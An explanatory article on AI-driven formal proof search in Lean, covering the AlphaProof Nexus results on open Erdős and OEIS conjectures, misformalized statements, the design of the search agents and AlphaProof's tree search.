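# AI-driven formal proof search on open mathematical problems

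## What formal proof search is and what the 2026 paper reports

Formal proof search is a method for proving mathematical theorems with AI. A language model writes a proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. If the check fails, the model reads the error message, changes the code and tries again, until the proof passes or the budget runs out. Earlier AI systems had found formal proofs for competition problems, but in research mathematics people had mostly used AI with Lean to check existing arguments. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports the first large trial of the method on open problems, using Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system.

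Formal proof search addresses the difficulty of spotting errors in proofs written by language models. A model can write three pages that read like a competent proof but contain one false step, such as a lemma that fails in one case or an appeal to a known theorem whose conditions do not hold. Only somebody who knows the area well is likely to notice the error.

Expert readers are scarce. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models answer ten research-level questions, and the models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). First Proof later ran a second batch, with ten new problems and four AI systems. About thirty expert referees, or three per problem, graded the answers blind, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified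 proofs of open problems*. Nobody could arrange the same attention for several hundred open problems, especially when most of the attempts will be wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore use the machine check to pick out the few proofs that deserve a mathematician's time.

### A small theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code that a program can check. The theorem below follows an example in *Tactic Mode*, a guide to LeanInteract, which is software that lets other programs run Lean.

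```lean
theorem five (n : Nat) : n = 5 → n = 5 := by
  intro h
  exact h
```

The first line names the theorem and states it: for every natural number n, if n equals 5, then n equals 5. The proof begins after the word `by`. In the official tutorial for Lean, stating a theorem creates a goal, which is a statement that still needs a proof. Here the goal looks like this:

```
n : Nat ⊢ n = 5 → n = 5
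```

Everything to the left of the symbol ⊢ is available for use, and the statement to the right is what remains to prove. A tactic is an instruction that changes a goal or finishes it. The tactic `intro h` assumes the "if" part and gives it the name h, which leaves a simpler goal:

```
n : Nat, h : n = 5 ⊢ n = 5
```

The assumption h is now exactly the goal, so the tactic `exact h` closes it. Since no other goal remains, the theorem is proved. Other tactics do whole calculations. For instance, `rfl` proves that 1 + 1 = 2 by working out both sides and finding them identical. A research proof works the same way over many more lines, and it also uses Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that people have already translated into Lean.

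Suppose the author does not yet know how to finish. Lean has a placeholder for this:

```lean
theorem five (n : Nat) : n = 5 → n = 5 := by
  intro h
  sorry
```

A Lean file with `sorry` in place of a missing proof still compiles, with a warning. This is important for AI search because a model can break a hard theorem into, for example, four intermediate claims, mark each as `sorry`, and use Lean to confirm that together they would prove the theorem. The model then has four smaller goals left to prove. A file that compiles but may still have gaps is called a proof sketch.

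### What the check guarantees

When Lean compiles a proof, the tactics run and produce a complete proof in a much more basic language, with every inference spelled out. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that proof against the rules of Lean's logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the program that finds a proof can be as complicated as anyone likes without adding to what a user must trust, because it has to deliver a proof in the kernel's language. (Strictly, this holds for proofs that a user exports and checks separately. Otherwise the user also trusts the parser and some other parts of Lean.) A language model that often makes mistakes therefore wastes computing time, but the kernel rejects its invalid proofs.

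Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it will reveal a gap even in a lemma far back in the file. A finished proof should depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The Lean reference manual separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from the question "what does the theorem statement mean", and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. If a mathematician wanted to show that n + 1 = 6 when n = 5, but typed the theorem above by mistake, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This is a serious risk with open problems. A mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean, called a misformalization, can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one, and a search over hundreds of conjectures is very good at finding the easy ones.

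### From GPT-f to AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas and colleagues trace the method back to GPT-f, a system that Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever described in 2020. GPT-f showed that language models could guide a search for machine-checkable proofs. Later systems got better at proposing the next tactic, picking useful theorems out of a library, and using older automated provers. In 2022 Draft-Sketch-Prove introduced a method in which the model first writes an informal outline of the argument, then turns it into formal steps. Several newer systems, including Hilbert and Aristotle, similarly separate planning a proof from working out its details.

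AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, was the first system to bring formal proving to the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, the competition for school students. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. For some of the problems it solved, it needed an extra stage of training on variants of the problem, which took a lot of compute. AlphaProof Nexus uses AlphaProof in a mode that takes less compute, as a tool for proving individual goals.

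The other ancestor is a family of systems that search for mathematical objects rather than proofs. In FunSearch, which DeepMind researchers and collaborators published in 2024, a language model writes programs that construct objects, such as a large set with a certain property. The system scores the results, keeps the better programs and prompts the model for variations on them, in imitation of evolution. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, has improved bounds and found new constructions in many areas of mathematics.

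There is no obvious way to apply this approach to proofs. If one program builds a set of 50 elements and the next builds a set of 52, the second is better and the search can build on it. But a proof either passes the check or fails it, and an unfinished proof has no score. The more elaborate version of AlphaProof Nexus, which borrows parts of AlphaEvolve, therefore uses a second language model to rank the unfinished proofs.

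Most earlier AI work with Lean on research mathematics started from a finished argument. Aristotle, for example, translated into Lean the proofs that other AI systems had written for several Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. (The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of more than 1,200 of them.) Another system, Gauss, produced a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. AlphaProof Nexus started with only a Lean statement of the problem, and the model had to find the argument while writing the code.

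### The declared set and the headline figures

The second contribution of *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a count of all the problems the AI tried, including those it failed to solve. This addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that people announce the problems AI solves but not the ones it fails on, so nobody knows the success rate. Outsiders often don't know the number of attempts or the amount of computing either.

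Tsoukalas and colleagues avoid most of this. They used every Lean statement of an open Erdős problem that was in Formal Conjectures, a public repository of conjectures in Lean, in early February 2026. They did not select among these statements, but the volunteers who write for the repository had already favoured problems that are easy to state in Lean.

The results were as follows:

| Set of open problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
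|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős entries in Formal Conjectures | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |

The OEIS is a reference work on sequences of whole numbers, and many of its entries include patterns that nobody has proved. According to the paper, running the models cost a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem.

An "entry" is one statement in Lean, and two of Bloom's numbered problems supplied two solved entries each, so the nine solved entries come from seven problems. The two solved questions that had been open longest, since 1970, are parts of the same problem. The cost figure leaves out what the team spent on the 344 Erdős entries that the agent did not solve. The team acknowledges that finding out which problems the agent could solve was itself a significant expense. The successes cluster in fields such as combinatorics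 and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed and a problem often breaks into manageable pieces.

Whether 2.5% is low depends heavily on the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom selected for interest and difficulty. They gave each of five AIs a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. GPT-6 Astra is a much newer model than the one inside AlphaProof Nexus, but the similar percentages should not be taken as evidence that AI had not improved between the two tests. The later set was harder by design, and AI had already solved a number of the more accessible problems by August.

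After the main run, the researchers retried the nine solved entries with a much simpler agent, which only alternates between writing Lean and reading the compiler's errors. To their surprise, it also solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. The paper also describes using the system in ongoing research projects, in fields ranging from graph theory to quantum optics.

### Authors, dates and reception

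The paper has twenty authors. George Tsoukalas, Anton Kovsharov and Sergey Shirobokov are listed first, in random order, and share equal credit with the last author, Swarat Chaudhuri, who led the project. Another author, Gergely Bérczi, is an associate professor at Aarhus University. According to the university, Bérczi was the first research mathematician to work with the system, and helped choose problems, validate solutions and write the proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

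Google DeepMind released the paper as a preprint on 21 May 2026, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October. Zhang Jiaxin's news report on the *Science* version, *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, gives the same headline counts as the preprint, 9 of 353 and 44 of 492.

Anyone can download the Lean proofs and check them. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, praises the team for publishing each proof in both Lean and ordinary prose, but notes that outsiders cannot use the full system, AlphaProof Nexus. He was one of three experts who assessed the work for the Science Media Center Germany when the *Science* article came out (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026), in *KI in der Mathematik*). The simple agent is easier to imitate, since it needs little more than Lean and a commercial language model, and the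 paper prints the agent's prompt in full.

Schmitt warns that the problems lie outside Schmitt's own field, but judges some of the solutions to be real progress on small questions that human researchers had tried and failed to answer. Others were only partial answers, or paralleled existing literature that nobody had recognised as a way to approach the problem. Schmitt considers the paper an interesting data point for May 2026, but its results much less significant than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published later that year.

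## Choosing open problems and stating them in Lean

AlphaProof Nexus can only work on conjectures already stated in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues used volunteers' Lean statements of the Erdős problems, and had Gemini, Google's language model, choose and translate the OEIS conjectures. These methods tend to yield different kinds of problem, so the solve rates of 2.5% for the Erdős problems and 8.9% for the OEIS conjectures do not measure the same thing.

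### The Erdős statements

Google DeepMind opened the Formal Conjectures repository to the public in May 2025. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. (Firsching is also an author of the AlphaProof Nexus paper.) A contributor writes a conjecture as a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, adds the ordinary wording as a comment, and tags the entry with its subject and status. The first tagged release had 2,615 statements, including 1,029 open conjectures. A later count gives 7,559 statements and 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors often write several statements for one problem, such as the full conjecture, a special case and a variant, so the 353 Erdős entries in the trial cover fewer than 353 problems.

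A contributor can state a conjecture only if Lean has definitions for the objects in it. Mathlib defines prime numbers, graphs and sets of integers, so an Erdős problem about these may take only a few lines to state. In a field that Mathlib barely covers, the contributor has to build the definitions first, and each one could introduce a mistake. Number theory and combinatorics account for more than half of the repository. Firsching and colleagues also acknowledge a bias towards famous conjectures and Erdős problems, which reflects what contributors like to work on.

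The "open" tag can be wrong too. Firsching and colleagues drew 100 statements tagged "open" at random as a fixed test set, and maintainers have since reclassified 17 of them as solved. For three of the 17, the answer was already in the literature when the statement was tagged. A system that proves one of these has rediscovered a known result, and checking the proof in Lean won't show that.

### The OEIS conjectures

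For the second set, Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. They prompted Gemini to select 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proving. An agent based on Gemini then wrote the Lean statements. A Lean upgrade caused problems with eight, leaving 492.

The last two criteria favour problems that an AI is likely to solve, while the first two favour problems it is less likely to solve. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the 8.9% may not hold for the other conjectures in the original 2,649.

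It is also unclear how hard anyone had tried to prove these conjectures. According to *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026), the 492 conjectures concern 444 sequences and have 127 proposers, but one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry lists no links or references. Volunteer editors approve every OEIS submission, which filters out contrived sequences. Adamczewski still thinks most of the conjectures have probably had little attention; Erdős problems, by contrast, have at least been listed in a well-known catalogue.

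One advantage of the OEIS set is that conjectures about whole numbers usually need only elementary operations, so there are fewer definitions to get wrong.

### The input file for Erdős problem #125

Problem #125 concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, ...). Set B is the same in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, ...). The set A + B contains every sum of a member of A and a member of B. The question, open since 1996, is whether A + B makes up a positive share of all whole numbers.

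Here is a simplified version of the input file, with a new theorem name, explanatory notes in brackets, and A and B in place of the Lean definitions of the two sets:

```lean
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- (room for extra definitions and lemmas)
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
      -- (the agent writes True or False here)
      default
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
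    ) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  -- (room for the proof)
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

In the real file, A appears as `{x : ℕ | (digits 3 x).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}}`, the set of natural numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. The next part of this section defines `lowerDensity`, a precise version of "share of all whole numbers".

Lines that start with two hyphens are comments, which Lean ignores. AlphaProof Nexus uses them to mark where the agent may edit. The agent can add definitions, lemmas and proof steps between the EVOLVE-BLOCK markers. It can change a value, in this case the word `default`, between the EVOLVE-VALUE markers. Everything else, including the expression to the right of ↔, has to stay as it is so that the agent can't replace the conjecture with something easier.

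The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". If the agent replaces `default` with `True`, it has to prove that A + B has positive lower density. If it writes `False`, it has to prove that A + B does not, and the proof has two directions. Deriving the density claim from `False` takes a single line, because anything follows from a falsehood. All the mathematical work is in the other direction, which assumes that the density is positive and derives a contradiction. In the example that Tsoukalas and colleagues print, the model reasoned for about five minutes, changed `default` to `False`, and set out to prove that the lower density is zero.

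Nobody knows in advance whether the statement in an open problem is true or false. The agent can try `True` in one attempt and `False` in the next, so the team does not have to run two separate searches.

An editable answer needs care, however, as Firsching and colleagues show with Erdős problem #274. The question is whether there is a group (a basic structure in algebra) that can be split up in a certain way. An early Lean version stated, for every group, that the answer was `True` if and only if that group could be split. With `True`, the theorem meant that every group could be split, and with `False`, that none could. If some groups could be split and others could not, the right answer would be yes, but neither theorem would be provable. The fix was to move "there is a group" inside the claim.

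Questions with a numerical answer have a different weakness. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, an agent could answer "the smallest number with this property" and then prove that this number equals itself. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), who built a simple proving agent at Meta, do not count such outputs as solutions. They either fix the answer beforehand or add conditions that rule out empty answers. Firsching and colleagues have moved answers into a separate definition, which fixes in advance what type of object the answer must be, but a person still has to judge whether the answer means anything.

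### Three meanings of density

To measure how much of the whole numbers a set S takes up, count the members of S from 1 to N and divide by N. For the even numbers, this ratio gets closer and closer to 1/2 as N grows. Mathematicians define three kinds of density from it:

- The **natural density** is the limit of the ratio as N grows, if there is one.
- The **lower density** is the limit inferior of the ratio, the lowest level that it keeps coming back to, or keeps getting arbitrarily close to, however far out one goes.
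- The **upper density** is the limit superior, the highest such level.

Every set of natural numbers has a lower and an upper density. If they are equal, their common value is the set's natural density; otherwise, it has none. For example, the set of numbers with an odd number of decimal digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999, and so on) has no natural density.

| N | Members up to N | Ratio |
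|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| 99 | 9 | 0.091 |
| 999 | 909 | 0.910 |
| 9,999 | 909 | 0.091 |
| 99,999 | 90,909 | 0.909 |

The ratio keeps swinging between values near 10/11 and values near 1/11, so the upper density is 10/11, the lower density is 1/11, and the natural density does not exist.

The original statements of Erdős problems #125 and #741(i) used "density" without specifying which kind. The agent first settled both problems for natural density, which turned out to be the wrong reading.

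Problem #741(i) asks whether every set A for which A + A has positive density can be split into two parts so that each part, added to itself, also has positive density. The agent first proved that the answer is no when "density" means natural density. That version is much easier to refute, because a split fails if the proportion of integers up to N in either sum doesn't converge as N grows, even if it stays large. Thomas Bloom observed that Erdős probably meant positive upper density. After the team amended the statement, the agent proved that the answer is yes.

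The amended version of problem #125 used lower density. A set can fail to have a positive natural density merely because its ratio keeps swinging, as in the table above, whether or not its lower density is positive. The agent then proved that the lower density of A + B is zero. This also answers the original version, since a set with lower density zero cannot have a positive natural density.

### How often the Lean statement is wrong

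Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalizations, and Firsching and colleagues sort them by where the error came in:

| Source of the error | Kind of error | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket in #1054 |
| Translation | Lean's types and operations | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" also covers the zeros beyond a polynomial's last term |
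| Translation | Misrepresentation of the text | 140 | A missing condition, or a wrong "for all" |
| Unstated assumption | Implicit convention | 23 | A question meant for large N, stated for every N |
| Original text | Slip in repeating the problem | 15 | "Equal to" in place of "at most" in #918 |
| Original text | Mathematical error | 1 | A missing upper bound in #728 |

About 87% of the errors arose in translating the text into Lean. A Lean expert can usually fix these by comparing the code with the text. Errors caused by an unstated convention are harder to catch, because the code may match the text exactly and only someone who knows the field will notice that specialists read the text differently.

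These figures count the errors that people found and fixed, so they do not give an error rate. The best evidence for a rate is Firsching and colleagues' audit of 100 statements sampled from the first release. They found 14 that did not match their source, and they treat this as a minimum. Seven of the 14 had small changes in meaning that left a valid problem at least as hard as the original. Four could not be proved as written. Only the other three, which made the claim weaker, could produce a false success.

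The agent solved only nine of 353 Erdős entries. If 3% of those entries were too weak, that would be about ten statements, or about as many as the agent solved. This comparison is rough because the audit covered solved problems and simple test statements. Errors may be more common in open problems, where nobody has a proof to compare the statement with. A weakened statement can also still be too hard for the agent. Even so, when an AI solves so few problems, a small error rate casts doubt on every success until somebody has read the statement.

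### Test lemmas and expert review

Formal Conjectures uses several checks to catch bad statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Contributors write small theorems to test new definitions, for instance that a particular number has or lacks the property being defined. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof on the statements to look for proofs and disproofs.

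For the OEIS set, which Gemini had translated, Tsoukalas and colleagues added an automatic test. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" showing that the Lean definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. If the definition started counting from 0 and the OEIS entry from 1, for example, the terms would usually disagree and the proof would fail.

A few terms do not determine a sequence, though. For example, the straight lines joining every pair of n points on a circle divide its interior into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5, but at most 31 for n = 6. A definition that doubled the count each time would pass a test on the first five terms.

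The lemmas also test only the definition of the sequence, so the conjecture about it can still be mistranslated. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a mathematician conjectures that a sequence never decreases, and the translation is "each term minus the one before it is at least 0". With natural numbers, this is true of every sequence, even one that decreases. The test lemmas would pass, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of the mistranslated conjecture.

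The other safeguard was expert review. Each time the agent solved an Erdős entry, experts on the team compared the Lean statement with the original problem. The team also reviewed the agent's OEIS proofs by hand, and the 44 it reports are those it found to be correctly stated and not previously proved. The team does not report whether it rejected any others, which would have helped show how well the automatic translation worked.

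Reviewing only the solved problems saves a great deal of expert time, but it leaves errors among the unsolved ones. If a translation mistake makes a problem impossible, the agent fails and nobody has a reason to check the statement. The audit of Formal Conjectures found four statements of this kind and three dangerous ones. Some of the agent's failures may therefore be due to mistranslation, and its solve rate on correctly stated problems could be slightly higher than reported.

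Reviewers can also share the translator's misunderstanding. When a word like "density" is ambiguous, they may compare the text and the code carefully and still find nothing wrong. The correction to #741(i) came from Bloom, who was not on the team.

Other people now use the unsolved OEIS statements as a benchmark. Adamczewski ran newer models on the same 492 conjectures and reports that the best model solved 147, but did not review the statements further. Adamczewski expects that at least some are wrong, and that wrong statements are probably easier to solve. This should not matter much for comparing models, but the 147 have had less scrutiny as mathematical results than the original 44.

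### Signs of a wrong statement

Better provers have turned out to be good at finding errors in formal statements. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets from Formal Conjectures that they had selected as open. The agent settled eight and also exposed several misformalizations by finding short disproofs of the Lean statements as written.

One of these was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces, a famous problem that was then still open. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a space has the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere, in a loose sense that allows stretching and squashing, then it is the same as the sphere in a much stricter sense. The Lean version left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two different points to have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Topologists seldom mention this condition because they normally treat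 it as part of the definition of a manifold.

Without that condition, the statement also covers spaces such as a line with two copies of the point zero, where every neighbourhood of one copy overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. Spaces with this kind of defect can satisfy the assumptions of the faulty Lean statement without being spheres, which makes that statement false but does not affect the real conjecture. The maintainers have since added the missing condition and a Lean proof that the old version was false.

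Moalla and colleagues list other errors. In a problem about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points, the Lean statement allowed negative areas and let the same point serve as two corners. Another problem required a single number as the answer for every N, although the quantity changes with N. Two graph-theory conjectures had the wrong quantity in their formulas, and h1 proved both after the researchers corrected them.

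A very short proof is the most obvious sign that a statement may be misformalized, and a reason to reread the statement before announcing a result. Firsching and colleagues report that when AlphaProof settles a statement in Formal Conjectures, inspection mostly turns up a misformalization. A short proof can still be genuine, as with the agent's proof of a variant of Erdős problem #138, which takes two paragraphs in ordinary language.

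A disproof that relies on a trivial case is stronger evidence that the problem was misstated. The trivial case is usually zero, the empty set, repeated points or a very small value of N. One statement in Formal Conjectures defined a slow-growing group by a bound that had to hold for every natural number n. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the bound also had to hold at n = 0, where it generally makes no sense. One can check for a misstatement by excluding the trivial case and running the search again. If the problem becomes hard again, the disproof had only found a gap in the wording.

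Finally, a proof may never use one of the theorem's conditions. A reader can test this by deleting the condition and checking whether the proof still compiles. Mathematicians usually include a condition because they think they need it, so an unused one suggests that something else in the statement has made the problem too easy. But the unused condition may itself be the mistake. When Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove Erdős problem #124, the Lean statement mistakenly included an extra condition. Aristotle's proof did not use that condition, so it still worked without it.

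## Running the search: the basic loop and the full agent

The search begins with a Lean file that states a conjecture and has a `sorry` where the proof should be. Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents that try to replace the `sorry` with a proof, and labelled them A to D. In all four, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file and reads the Lean compiler's response. The agents differ in what else they have:

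| Agent | Can call AlphaProof on single goals | Shares unfinished proofs in a common pool |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D (full) | Yes | Yes |

Agent D produced the main results on the Erdős problems and the OEIS conjectures. Agent A, the simple agent, later solved the same nine Erdős problems.

### The basic agent

Agent A works in episodes. An episode is one session with the model, during which the model can make many edits. The whole procedure is short:

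```
sketch = the starting file
repeat until the budget runs out:
    open a new session with the prompt and the sketch
    while the model asks for an edit:
        make the edit, compile the file, return any errors
    if the file compiles and still states the original theorem:
        keep it as the new sketch
        if it has no sorry left: stop, the proof is complete
    otherwise:
        go back to the sketch from before the session
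```

The model edits by search-and-replace, specifying a piece of text in the file and its replacement, so it doesn't have to rewrite a long file to change one line. Lean compiles the file after every edit, so the model receives any errors before it makes the next one.

For a toy example, suppose the file asks for a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
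    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

In Mathlib, "a is even" means that a = r + r for some number r. The model might replace `sorry` with these lines:

```lean
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨x + y, by rfl⟩
```

The first two lines name the halves, so that a = x + x and b = y + y. The last line gives x + y as half of a + b. This is the right idea, but the file doesn't compile, because the tactic `rfl` only calculates and this step also needs the facts about a and b. The error message shows the equation that failed. The model can replace `by rfl` with `by omega`, a tactic that does simple arithmetic using the available facts, and the file compiles.

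On an open problem, the model often runs out of ideas before it has filled every gap. It may still end the episode if the file compiles. A separate program, SafeVerify, then checks that the model has not changed the theorem or added an axiom. If the file fails, the agent discards the whole episode, including any good ideas in it. The prompt therefore includes a warning never to stop on code that doesn't compile.

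Most of the rest of the prompt is advice about how to work. A model that gets stuck should try special cases, or prove a more general or more limited version of the problem as a separate lemma. It should use every edit it has and not leave work for a later session. The prompt also includes the story of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

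Tsoukalas and colleagues run many copies of this loop at once. The copies start from the same file, share nothing, and stop when one finds a proof. They soon diverge because a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. Each copy keeps only its latest sketch, so if it starts on a hopeless approach, it can't return to a better earlier sketch. The best protection is another copy that took a different approach early on.

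### Why each episode starts afresh

Programmers call this design a "Ralph loop", after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. According to HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published it in July 2025 as a one-line script that repeatedly fed the same prompt to a coding agent. In Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley recommends it as a way to manage "context rot" and avoid "compaction", though each new session starts with no memory of the reasoning in the last one.

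A model's context is all the text it has to work from: the prompt, its own earlier reasoning, its edits and the error messages. Context rot is the decline in a model's performance as this text gets longer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a coding model averaged 154 turns and eight million tokens (pieces of words) per problem on one set of programming problems.

The most relevant evidence on how accumulated failures affect a model comes from web search. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models difficult questions that required many searches. As failed attempts accumulated in the context, the models became more likely to give up or to offer an answer they were unsure of, long before the context was full. This happened even on questions that the same model could answer on other tries.

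Telling the models to keep going made almost no difference. On one benchmark, the share of GLM-4.7 runs that ended this way went from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the context worked much better. When GLM-4.7 summarized its history each time it grew too long and continued from the summary, its accuracy rose from 34% to 49%. It also made more than twice as many tool calls, so much of the benefit probably came from working longer. That is still useful for a prover that may have to fail dozens of times before it succeeds. It also suggests that the line in agent A's prompt about not giving up easily may help less than the fresh start.

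Compaction means replacing the history with a summary, as Xia and colleagues did. The summary may leave out something important. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a run in which a faulty setting made 98.3% of the full summaries fail. The agents were left with a short fragment of their history, repeated finished work, and took an average of 30 turns, up from 22.

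Agent A avoids this by carrying over only the Lean file, which contains the progress itself rather than a summary of it. Any lemma proved in an earlier episode is there with its proof, and the compiler can check it again in the new session. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) tests a similar idea on everyday computer tasks by building an agent's context around the things it has produced instead of an account of how it produced them. This raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on one benchmark from 43.9% to 49.7%.

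A failed approach leaves no lemma in the code, so without a record of the failure the next session may well try it again. The agent therefore writes what it has learned into the file as comments. These comments are the only part of the file that nobody checks. If the agent wrongly notes that a method cannot work, later sessions may avoid a good method.

Some evidence weighs against cutting the context. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models artificial tasks such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions. Success fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell faster when the models saw only a shortened history. Mittal attributes this to models relying on their own earlier reasoning. Most of the models were small or old, and one unnoticed slip in these tasks spoiled everything after it. Lean's compiler removes that problem by checking each step,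 as Mittal recommends doing where possible. But the compiler can't detect a poor strategy, and a fresh session may lose the half-formed idea that would have led to a better one. These studies make the case for fresh starts plausible, but they don't settle it because none of them tested theorem provers.

### AlphaProof as a tool

Agent B is agent A with one more tool, the specialized prover AlphaProof. While working on a sketch, the model can send the sketch's open goals to AlphaProof, which tries to prove or disprove each one. The model can then work on the plan of the proof and leave routine steps to AlphaProof.

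AlphaProof is built around a network with three billion parameters, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The network reads a Lean goal and produces two things: a list of tactics to try, and an estimate of how many more tactics a proof will need. AlphaProof uses these to grow a tree, in which each branch is a tactic and each branching point is the set of goals that remains. It grows the tree through repeated "simulations", each with three steps:

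1. Starting from the original goal, AlphaProof follows the branches that look most promising, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, until it reaches a point it has not explored.
2. The network suggests tactics there. Lean runs them, and AlphaProof discards any that produce an error.
3. The network estimates the distance to a finished proof, and AlphaProof uses the estimate to update every branch on the path it took.

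Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. If one part seems to need three more tactics and the other eight, AlphaProof counts the position as eight tactics from the end. It works on the harder part first, which makes sense because proving the easier part doesn't help if the harder one turns out to be impossible.

AlphaProof can also try to disprove a goal by proving its negation. In the agent, a disproof is often as useful as a proof, because a language model may propose an intermediate claim that sounds right but is false, and without a disproof could spend many episodes trying to prove it.

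AlphaProof Nexus typically stops AlphaProof after 400 simulations on a goal, and also sets a time limit, so that a single false or very hard goal doesn't hold up the search. The simulation limit is low, but AlphaProof can still prove nontrivial goals within it. Hubert and colleagues report that the fully trained AlphaProof solved about 30% of past Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with 300 simulations each.

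In agent D, the model can make up to five AlphaProof calls and 90 edits in an episode. One call can cover all the open goals in the sketch. The prompt differs from agent A's to suit AlphaProof. The model must not use one `sorry` for a goal that takes several steps of reasoning, because AlphaProof does best on small goals. It should also remove irrelevant assumptions before each `sorry`, so that AlphaProof has less to search through. However, removing an assumption that the proof needs can make the goal false.

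For each goal, AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or neither to the model. A proof goes straight into the file. A disproof means that this step of the plan has to change. If AlphaProof returns neither, the model has to judge whether the goal is false or just too big for 400 simulations.

### The recorded run on problem #125

Tsoukalas and colleagues print part of a run in which the model had to make this judgement. In problem #125, A is the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B is defined the same way in base 4. The model had already chosen the answer `False`, so it had to prove that A + B has lower density zero.

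The model wrote a sketch with four open goals and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved three. The remaining goal was large. The model kept its plan, split that goal into smaller lemmas, and called AlphaProof again. This time AlphaProof proved all six goals.

The team later wrote out the argument in ordinary language. The proof is a chain of modest claims that can each be checked separately, which illustrates why smaller lemmas can help.

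The first claim bounds the value of the last few digits. For a number a in A, the last k base-3 digits have their largest value when they are all 1, and that value is (3^k − 1)/2, just under half of 3^k. Similarly, the last m base-4 digits of a number b in B have a value of at most (4^m − 1)/3, just under a third of 4^m.

Suppose 3^k and 4^m were the same number, M. Then every sum a + b would be a multiple of M plus a remainder less than M/2 + M/3, or five sixths of M. If we divided the whole numbers into blocks of length M, the sums would fall only in the first five sixths of each block.

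The proof relies mainly on the fact that the multiple of M is itself a sum of a number from A and a number from B, namely what was left of a and b after the cut. So a block can contain sums only if its position in the line of blocks (counting from 0) belongs to A + B. Gaps in A + B among the small numbers therefore reappear as whole empty blocks further out, and the nonempty blocks have gaps too. If A + B fills a certain share of the numbers up to N, it fills at most about five sixths of that share up to M × N.

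Powers of 3 and 4 are never equal (apart from 1), so the proof has to allow for an error. They can be close, as with 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256, and a classical theorem of Dirichlet implies that there are arbitrarily large pairs whose ratio is as close to 1 as needed. With a close enough pair the error is small, and the proof uses the weaker factor of 0.99 instead of five sixths.

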